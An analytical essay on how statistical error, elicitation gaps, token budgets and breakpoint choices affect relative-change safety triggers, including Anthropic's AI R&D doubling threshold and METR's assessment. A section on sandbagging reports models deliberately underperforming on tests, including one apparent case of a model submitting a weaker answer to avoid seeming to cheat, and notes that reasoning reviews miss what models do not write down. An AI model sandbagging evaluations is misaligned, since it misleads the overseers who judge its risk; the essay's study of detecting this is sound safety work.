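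Choosing the best result for the new model has the opposite effect. If a company tests ten equally capable versions and reports the highest score, that score will average 55.4%. If it is compared with the score of a single older model that is just as capable, the 10% rule would fire about half the time. Developers sometimes select results this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the public ranking site Chatbot Arena, found that Meta, Google and OpenAI could test many versions privately and publish only the best.

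When Anthropic tracks the progress of its models over time, it uses each model's highest-scoring configuration and leaves out every model that did not set a new record. Both choices can favor lucky scores, but luck matters less here than on a single benchmark because each score combines results from many tests.

Even the last fully assessed model can have a baseline score inflated by luck, since a high score triggered its assessment. If two models both have a true score of 50% and the newer one causes a false alarm on a 200-question test, its measured score averages about 53.5%. Using that score as the next baseline would raise the next threshold from 55% to about 59%. The company can avoid this by measuring the model again during the full assessment and using only the second score as the baseline. New questions are better, since repeating the old ones reduces only the answer variance.

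## When testing fails to bring out what a model can do

The same test conditions can reveal more of one model's ability than another's. For example, a token limit may hardly affect the old model but stop the new one halfway through tasks it could have finished. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, including by writing better prompts, building better tools, allowing more tokens or attempts, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow kind of task).

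Evaluators can always try another way to raise a model's score, so the "best" score it can reach needs a limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets that limit at the score a model would probably reach after about as much enhancement as a motivated attacker would carry out. This is the model's attainable performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between it and the measured score. A government agency could get more out of a model than an amateur could, so the gap has no definite size until the company decides which attackers it is worried about. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats any capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method as a claim about a test configuration.

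Fine-tuning blurs the definition, because it can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already knows. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical way to tell the two apart. The distinction mostly doesn't matter for a safety trigger, because if an attacker could do the same training, they could get the resulting ability either way.

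### How the gap changes a jump

If a model's attainable score is T and its gap is G, its measured score is T − G. With 1 for the old model and 2 for the new one, the measured jump in percentage points is:

(T₂ − G₂) − (T₁ − G₁) = (T₂ − T₁) − (G₂ − G₁)

The measured jump is the true jump minus the change in the gap. The table applies a 20% rule to three made-up cases, ignoring sampling error.

| Attainable score | Gap in points | Measured score | True rise | Measured rise | 20% rule |
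|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 58% | 10, then 10 | 40% to 48% | 16% | 20% | Fires |
| 50% to 65% | 5, then 15 | 45% to 50% | 30% | 11% | Silent |
| 50% to 50% | 15, then 5 | 35% to 45% | 0% | 29% | Fires |

As with shared test conditions, a constant gap cancels out when the jump is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a percentage of the baseline. In the first row, both jumps are 8 points, but the measured one is a larger percentage rise because its baseline is lower.

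If the false alarm in the last row came from better prompts, rerunning the old model with those prompts would reveal it. The miss in the second row is worse because no one could detect it from the scores. Rerunning the old model under the same conditions would produce 45% again.

### Better tools

The gap between a model's measured score and what it can do can be nearly as large as the score itself. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with a simple scaffold that had three tools and a limit of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. With the best public scaffold known to use it, the same model solved 62.2%. A company that switched from one scaffold to the other between tests would measure a relative rise of about 88% in an unchanged model.

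Pimpale and colleagues then forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would be 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. For Cybench, they forecast 55% and 66%. They suspected that the gap was smaller on Cybench mainly because few people had tried to improve results there. A small known gap can therefore mean that little work has gone into raising scores. The forecasts are based on few leading models and leave out the effect of giving models more computation per task.

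The gap on SWE-bench may have narrowed since then. A commenter on the forum post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* puts Claude Opus 4 at 67% with a minimal scaffold, against 74% otherwise. If those figures are right, the score with a simple scaffold roughly doubled between the two models, from 33% to 67%, while the best score rose by only 19%, from 62.2% to 74%. A 20% rule would have fired on the simple-scaffold scores but not on the best scores. The two simple scaffolds were different and the later figures come from a forum comment, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

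### More tokens and attempts

How much a higher token limit raises scores depends heavily on the benchmark. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on 12 FrontierMath problems from 1 million to 10 million tokens, scores rose by 11.7 points on average. Going beyond the usual limits added 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

If testing understated every model's score by the same number of points, the error would cancel out of a jump measured in points, so differences between models matter more for a trigger than the average gap. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain with a spread of 11.0 points, almost as large as the gain itself. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving at larger ones.

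The relative gains from resubmitting answers ranged from 11% on FrontierMath to 71% on Humanity's Last Exam. If a company allowed resubmission only for its new model, that alone could trigger a 10% rule on all five benchmarks.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of older and newer models on cyberattack tasks, run with the security company Irregular, at up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

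If a model gains b points per doubling, the test budget is B and the attacker's budget is A, the part of the gap due to tokens is:

G = b × log₂(A/B)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate would rise by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Suppose an older model also scores 5% at 2 million tokens but gains only 2 points per doubling, reaching 14% at 50 million. A company testing at 2 million tokens would measure no difference between the models, but an attacker with the larger budget would succeed more than twice as often with the new one.

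Time horizons also depend on the token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lifted the best models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks (at an 80% chance of success, not METR's 50%) from roughly two hours to 14. The upward trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

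These results suggest that triggers miss capability gains when a company keeps a small testing budget fixed as its models improve. Raising the budget only for the new model causes the opposite error, a false alarm. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research, warns that a system can look better because more was spent on running it than on the baseline. It also cites an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), which found that well-known papers on agent benchmarks disclosed almost nothing about the cost of running the models. Readers of such papers can't tell how much of a jump came from a bigger budget.

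### Lower bounds on Mythos Preview

Time and token limits also affected the outside tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, external testers gave models an unpublished machine-learning problem to see how many of five key insights they would rediscover. Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four. The testers said Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly for lack of time, and Anthropic describes the results as a lower bound. The results of external cyber tests are also a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the token limit.

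A rise from two insights to four would set off almost any relative-change trigger, so the time limit could not have caused a miss in this comparison, but it could cause a false alarm in the next one. If Mythos Preview becomes the baseline and its successor gets more time, the successor might find all five insights for that reason alone, a rise of 25%. A trigger is more likely to miss a real jump when the new model's score is only a lower bound on its capability, and more likely to raise a false alarm when the baseline score is.

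### Gains after the test

Even excellent elicitation covers only the methods that exist when the company runs its tests, and people who use the model afterwards invent better ones. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe gains from extra computation per task, from better software around the model (scaffolds), and from assets that the developer's testers never had, such as classified data. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Building a scaffold costs far less than training a model, and once someone publishes a good scaffold, anyone can copy it.

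Some of Anthropic's staff expected gains of this kind from Mythos Preview. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the respondents.

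A trigger that compares models only at release can't fire on any of these gains, because no new model has appeared. It can also miss them at the next release. Suppose the old model's attainable score was 50% when the company fully assessed it, and new tools have since raised that to 60%. The next model reaches 65% with the same tools. Comparing both models with those tools shows a rise of 8%, so a 20% rule doesn't fire, although attackers can now do 30% better than when the company last examined the risk.

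To decide whether an old assessment still holds, the company should therefore also compare the new model's result with the score the old model could have reached at the time of that assessment. It should first exclude score changes caused by things that don't help attackers, such as a repaired grader, or it will get false alarms.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can do, so testing new models remains the best use of effort. Goemans and colleagues accept that most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, but reply that cheaper and better methods let more people reach a dangerous level even if the maximum capability doesn't rise. That seems right, so a model can become more dangerous without anyone releasing a better one.

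Developers can respond by retesting released models. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests forecasting improvements in scaffolding and training methods, and rerunning evaluations as they arrive. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may treat results as valid for a limited time, because abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible within months. Goemans and colleagues add that developers could watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques. Developers can then apply the same relative-change trigger to a retest, using the model's earlier score as the baseline.

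### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. If a new model sandbags and the old one didn't, the measured jump in capability will be smaller than the real one.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train some models to underperform on certain tests. A second team tried to pick them out from a group that included honest models, but couldn't do so reliably. Briefly training the models on the test task restored the full performance of all the underperforming ones, but it sometimes also raised the scores of honest models. A company that gave this training only to its new model could therefore cause a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that underperform for their own reasons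 might respond differently from those trained to do so.

Evaluators also look for direct signs of underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

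For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another Claude model grade 1,000 test transcripts for refusals and signs of deliberate underperformance. A researcher then read the 20 most suspicious transcripts or excerpts and found one possible case of deliberate underperformance, in which the model submitted a weaker answer, apparently to avoid looking as though it had cheated. Anthropic also ran its biology tests on a version without the usual safety training, so that ordinary refusals would not lower the scores.

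On this evidence, small budgets and weak tools have probably distorted scores more than deliberate underperformance has. But reviews of written reasoning can miss whatever a model doesn't write down. Anthropic also acknowledges that some risk remains because it did not fine-tune Mythos Preview on its tests of covert abilities.

### Adding a safety margin

The usual remedy for weak elicitation is a safety margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins. A margin is simple to apply to a fixed capability level. If danger begins at 70%, a model that scores 60% counts as over the threshold with a 15-point margin.

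Adding a margin is much less simple with a relative-change trigger. If the company adds the same margin to both scores, a jump in points stays the same but a percentage rise gets smaller, so the precaution makes a percentage-based rule less sensitive. For example, with 10 points added to each score, the missed improvement in the second row of the table would go from 55% to 60%, a rise of 9% instead of 11%.

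The company has to add the margin to the new score alone to allow for growth in the gap. In the same case, the baseline is 45%, so the 20% rule fires at 54%. The new model scored 50%, so a margin of at least 4 points would catch it, but a margin of 9 points would also set off the trigger for a model that scores the same as the baseline. The company can't find this narrow useful range without knowing how much the gap has grown. If the gap had grown to 20 points instead of 15, the new model would have scored 45%, and no margin could have separated it from an unchanged model.

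*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls it an open question how much elicitation effort is appropriate, and the measurements above don't suggest a standard figure. Extra tokens added between 0.3 and about 12 points, and a better scaffold added 29. Past experience is also least helpful after a large jump in capability, which is when the trigger matters most. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gains from elicitation if a model is only slightly better, but may need many new experiments after a larger jump.

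A company can at least measure part of the margin for tokens by running both models at several budgets and checking how fast each score is still rising at the largest one. If the new model gains 5 points per doubling and the old one gains 2, an attacker with four times the test budget would see a jump 6 points larger than the company measured. AISI is working on forecasts of this kind and on ways to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result. A flat curve is weaker evidence, since a poor scaffold can also stop a model from using more tokens.

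Closing the gap may be cheaper than guessing its size. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 200 similar tasks would cost about $10,000 per model. Better scaffolds are harder to allow for, because nobody can measure the effect of a tool that doesn't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues also consider gains from computation easier to forecast than gains from new systems. I'd therefore use a measured margin for tokens and rely on retests after release for new tools, instead of adding a round number to cover every possible problem.

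## A trigger on the rate of progress: Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's doubling threshold compares how fast models are improving now with how fast they improved before. Measuring one rate of progress takes at least two scores, so comparing two rates takes at least three. Errors in any of those scores, whether from a lucky choice of questions, a change of hardware or a token limit, carry over into the comparison. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

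### The wording of the rule

The rule concerns AI systems that automate research or greatly speed it up, above all research on AI itself. Better models could help to build still better ones, and dangerous abilities might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. Under the policy of July 8, 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

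- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed, "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that a continuing trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

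An extended rate is one that lasted for at least three model generations. Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined nine-fold increase. Two such years bring an 81-fold increase, which a company progressing at double the rate achieves in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity, which is an input to progress, would not necessarily double the rate.

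The two baselines can give different results. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 units a year and still do, but would now improve by only 5 without help from AI. AI has doubled the rate compared with what Anthropic would otherwise expect, but progress is no faster than before. The threshold is not met in this case, which Anthropic revised the rule in July partly to settle. The company reasons that whatever is slowing progress might continue to cancel out the help from AI. Now suppose progress has risen from 10 units a year to 20, but hiring alone would have raised it to 18. Progress has doubled compared with the past, but AI has added little, so the threshold is not met here either.

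The policy does not specify how sure Anthropic must be that the rate of progress has doubled. It also sets no minimum period for measuring the new rate, although the old rate must be measured over three generations.

When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research and keep comprehensive records of its internal AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. An outside organisation must review any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

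### One index from many benchmarks

To measure progress over several years, Anthropic needs a scale that covers both old and new models. No single benchmark does this for long, because strong models saturate it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability index using item-response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which can include models it has not released.

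Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were one exam question. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and steepness a, the model's expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The steepness determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. With a steepness of 0.1, two made-up benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 160 give these scores:

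| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 180 | 98% | 88% |

In practice, nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties beforehand. The analyst works them out from the scores:

1. Collect the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so the table has many gaps.
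2. Guess a capability for every model, and a difficulty and steepness for every benchmark, and use the formula to predict every score in the table.
3. Adjust all the guesses together until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores.
4. Fix the scale, for instance by assigning set values to two well-known models.

An old model that took only the easier test and a new one that took only the harder test can be placed on the same scale, because models that took both tests show how far apart the difficulties are. If the old and new models each scored 50% on their own test, the new model is 20 points ahead, although the two never answered the same question.

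The index is much less precise when a model is near the top of every benchmark. On the easier test, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points to a model's estimated capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% adds 7 points. If the index normally rises by 13.6 points a year, the rise from 98% to 99% looks like half a year of progress.

Doubling every distance on the scale doubles both the old and new speeds, so the choice of units doesn't affect their ratio. But stretching only the upper part of the scale would make recent progress look faster. We can't tell from the scores alone whether 10 points near the top represent as much progress as 10 points lower down, because that depends on assumptions about how difficulty is distributed.

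### From the index to a slope ratio

The analyst next plots each model's index against its date and fits a line with one bend. Before the bend, or breakpoint, the index rises by b points a year, and afterwards by b′ points a year:

- up to the breakpoint τ, index = A + b·t
- after it, index = A + b·τ + b′·(t − τ)

Here t is the date and A is the starting level. The slope ratio is b′/b. If the index rose by 13.6 points per year before the bend and 27.2 points per year after it, the ratio is 2.

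The two pieces meet at the breakpoint, so this method turns a sudden jump into a steeper slope. Suppose the latest model scores 5 points above the old trend, T years after the breakpoint. A line from the breakpoint to this model is 1 + 5/(13.6 × T) times as steep as the old trend. This ratio is 1.4 if the breakpoint is a year before the model, 1.7 if it is six months before, 2.5 if it is three months before and 3.9 if it is six and a half weeks before. The scores are the same in all four cases, but only the last two would set off a doubling trigger.

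### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The intervals around these figures were wide because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure a model at that level. Most of the range was above 2, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold.

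Anthropic gave four reasons. It traced the gains it could identify to specific advances that human researchers had made without much help from the models of the time. It checked early reports that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions and found the contributions smaller than they had first seemed. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a much larger productivity gain. In everyday use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

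The first reason is the strongest, because the rule requires a plausible link to automated research as well as a doubling. If people made the advances without AI help, the rule should not trigger even at a ratio of 4.3. But outsiders could not check whether they did, since Anthropic did not publish what the advances were.

The evidence from staff is weaker. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research, which relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially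 speed up research before it could fully automate it.

Other explanations for the jump did not involve automated research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether it was a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or the result of extra compute. Mythos was also a new model family above Opus, so comparing Mythos Preview with earlier Opus models was partly a comparison between tiers. The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.7, was much weaker than Mythos Preview and closer to the old trend. In the spring, a one-off jump therefore explained the public results about as well as lasting acceleration did.

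### Precision takes time

The obvious response is to wait for more models. Suppose each model's index has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the old slope is exactly 13.6 points a year. If the analyst calculates the new slope from two models released T years apart, the standard error of the slope ratio is:

SE of slope ratio = √2 × 1.5 / (13.6 × T)

The √2 accounts for errors in both models' scores. The standard error is 0.45 for models 0.35 years (about four months) apart and 0.16 for models a year apart. The table shows how often a trigger set at a ratio of 2 would err in each case, assuming a normal distribution.

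| Time between the models | Standard error of the ratio | False alarms if the true ratio is 1.5 | Misses if the true ratio is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 years | 0.62 | 21% | 21% |
| 0.35 years | 0.45 | 13% | 13% |
| 0.5 years | 0.31 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 year | 0.16 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If progress has not sped up, the trigger fires only about 1% of the time, even with models four months apart. It is much worse at telling a moderate acceleration from a doubling. Like the 10% rule, it misses half of the changes that are exactly at its threshold, however long the company waits.

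Releasing more models in the same period hardly reduces the standard error. With five models spread evenly over a year, it falls only from 0.16 to 0.14, because the models in the middle add little information about the slope. The time between the first and last models matters most.

A company that waits a year instead of four months therefore gets an estimate nearly three times as precise. But if the rate of progress has doubled, its models gain another 18 points in those extra eight months, a gain that would have taken almost 16 months at the old rate. The trigger is meant to warn of such a doubling, so waiting for a precise estimate defeats much of its purpose.

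The old slope is uncertain too. If it comes from two models 19 months apart with the same standard error, its error alone gives a ratio near 2 a standard error of about 0.20. Combining the errors in quadrature raises the total standard error after a year of new data from 0.16 to 0.25. Waiting longer can't bring the total below 0.20, because the old models' scores don't become more precise.

### Choosing the breakpoint afterwards

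The error rates in the table apply only if the analyst chose the starting model in advance. An analyst who looks at the plot first will tend to place the bend where the scores begin to rise steeply, which is often just after a model that scored low by chance.

Suppose three older models came out at about the same time, 0.35 years before the newest one, and the true slope ratio is 1.5. If an analyst chooses in advance which of the three starts the new line, the false alarm rate is 13%. Choosing whichever gives the steepest slope raises the rate to about 28%.

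The choice of which model versions to plot also matters. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous forum commenter who redrew METR's graph of the AECI, noticed that two unreleased models share dates with public ones but have scores that differ from theirs by 1.6 to 1.7 points. That gap is slightly larger than the standard error assumed above and equals about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year.

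Statistical software can choose the breakpoint by a fixed rule, which stops analysts from picking a convenient date. Epoch AI has used a criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises extra bends. The penalty makes a false bend less likely, because a single straight line can score better than a bent one. But an interval for the slope ratio is too narrow if the analyst calculates it as though the breakpoint were known in advance.

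Epoch AI also compares the bent line with smooth curves, such as exponential growth. If progress actually follows such a curve, it accelerates with no breakpoint, and the slope ratio depends on which two periods the analyst compares. A later or shorter recent period then gives a higher ratio.

The best way to check a suspected bend in April is to look at models released afterwards, because their scores played no part in choosing the date. This check was possible by the autumn, and it weakened the case for a single jump.

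### Using the fastest past rate

Comparing new progress with the fastest past rate has the opposite effect on errors, making the rule miss more real doublings. Luck has probably exaggerated the fastest of several past rates, just as it tends to exaggerate the highest of several benchmark scores.

Suppose a company measures progress over three separate past years, all with a true slope of 13.6 points a year, and calculates each slope from two models with the same standard error as before. The highest of the three measured slopes will average about 15.4, so on average the company would have to measure about 30.8 points a year, instead of 27.2, to count a doubling. If progress has truly doubled and the company measures it over one year, the rule fires only 17% of the time, compared with 50% if the company had chosen a single past period in advance.

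The clause still makes sense because a company that has just had a slow year will seem to accelerate when it returns to normal, and comparing against the fastest past rate guards against that false alarm. An average over all past periods would be more precise, but only if the underlying rate had been constant.

The clause also requires Anthropic to decide when AI's contribution to research became significant. If coding assistants were already speeding up work in the baseline period, the past rate includes some of the acceleration that the rule is supposed to detect. Ending the baseline period earlier avoids this but leaves fewer models and older benchmarks.

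### The August report and the figure of 1.97

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered models as of July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report said that AI had made research significantly faster and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

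*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

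METR was right about this. In the illustration above, even models a year apart leave a standard error of 0.16, about five times the gap between 1.97 and 2, so a measurement can't establish whether a figure that close to 2 is above or below it. Both descriptions were accurate, but "not yet" gave the public the impression that the threshold was still some way off.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". If they had, the public report missed the crossing, and nobody outside the company heard of the possibility for more than three months.

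### METR's assessment

On the same day, METR published a larger study based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not itself test the unreleased models.

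Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is a judgement based on all the evidence, and the slope ratios are only one part of it:

| Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
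| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models or its assumption about how difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. More testing of the same models could narrow the interval but could not show which assumption is right.

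If we treat the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the estimate of 1.9 as a spread of plausible values, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is at least 2. The evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling, because a ratio of 1, which would mean no acceleration, is well outside the interval in the main analysis.

METR relied on other internal evidence as well as the index, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not have settled the question. Outsiders can examine the weakest part of the argument but have to take the rest on trust.

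### The case for a real doubling

The unreleased models are the best public evidence of lasting acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that they rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a single step up with no change in slope, because progress continued at the faster pace afterward. The public models alone leave that possibility open. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

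METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% figure is subjective and quite uncertain. But the rule only requires that a substantial contribution from automated research be plausible, and the evidence meets that standard more easily than the standard of a doubling.

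In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

In her post, Cotra also estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that labour may now have to increase about tenfold.

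In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average, which is similar to Cotra's estimate. Both numbers are rough, because Cotra's estimate depends on a very simple model of research and the staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### The case for something less

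The data may instead reflect a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay, who used an AI model to refit the lines, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches METR's data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached roughly double the old rate only recently. These refits come from a forum comment and leave out some models, but they show how much a slope ratio can fall when the fit allows a jump.

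The baseline may also be too low. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. The ratio is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration is an artefact.

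The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in a comment on METR's report, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The slope of the best ECI scores across the industry roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

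The policy doesn't specify whether "the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed" includes other companies' models. If it does, OpenAI's rate after 2024 could be the baseline, since few people credit AI assistance for that earlier speed-up. Anthropic's recent slope is only somewhat higher than OpenAI's, by nostalgebraist's account, so the ratio would be far below 2. If the baseline includes only Anthropic's models, the ratio is close to 2.

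METR's unpublished evidence may resolve the objection, since it includes data on how Anthropic trains its models. With only the public data, it is hard to distinguish a late benefit of reasoning training from a benefit of automated research. Hiring is a third possible cause, since two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named it as a major factor. The public evidence supports an acceleration by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, with AI as a likely cause but not the only one.

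The measurements also mainly cover tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. The index may therefore overstate progress in overall capabilities, which is what the rule refers to.

### A threshold met on expectation

In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A second amendment followed on November 10. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by then the company had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

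One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this is compatible with the filing, which concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. The rule allows this because it applies whether Anthropic observes a doubling or expects one.

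The word "expect" partly solves the problem of delay. Anthropic didn't have to wait for another year of models to narrow the interval, and it could take account of unfinished models and internal forecasts. But outsiders can't repeat the calculation, and the company published no figure for its expectation, so they have no standard error to argue about as they would with a slope ratio.

Because the policy sets no standard of proof, Anthropic could have defended several dates for the trigger. If a doubling only had to be plausible, the August report would arguably have triggered the rule. If the best estimate had to be about 2, METR's assessment would have triggered it in November. If Anthropic had to be 95% sure that the true ratio was at least 2, a measurement with a standard error of 0.25 would have to be about 2.4, and the rule would not have been triggered yet.

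## Choosing a threshold from the costs of false alarms and misses

Whether a company should act on a plausible doubling or wait until it is 95% sure depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A false alarm wastes assessors' time and may delay a release, while a miss can give attackers access to a dangerous model before anyone has examined it. If the company can estimate how much worse a miss is and how often real jumps occur, it can calculate the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

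Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the general formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 as part of a theory for detecting electronic signals. Commercial weather forecasters were using it by the mid-1970s.

### The cost-minimising threshold

Suppose a new model is either no better than the old one or D points better. Before the test, the company assigns probability p to the D-point improvement. The measured change, x, is normally distributed around the true change with standard error s. A false alarm costs F, the price of an unnecessary full assessment. The loss from a miss, M, is the expected harm from skipping a necessary assessment, minus the price of that assessment.

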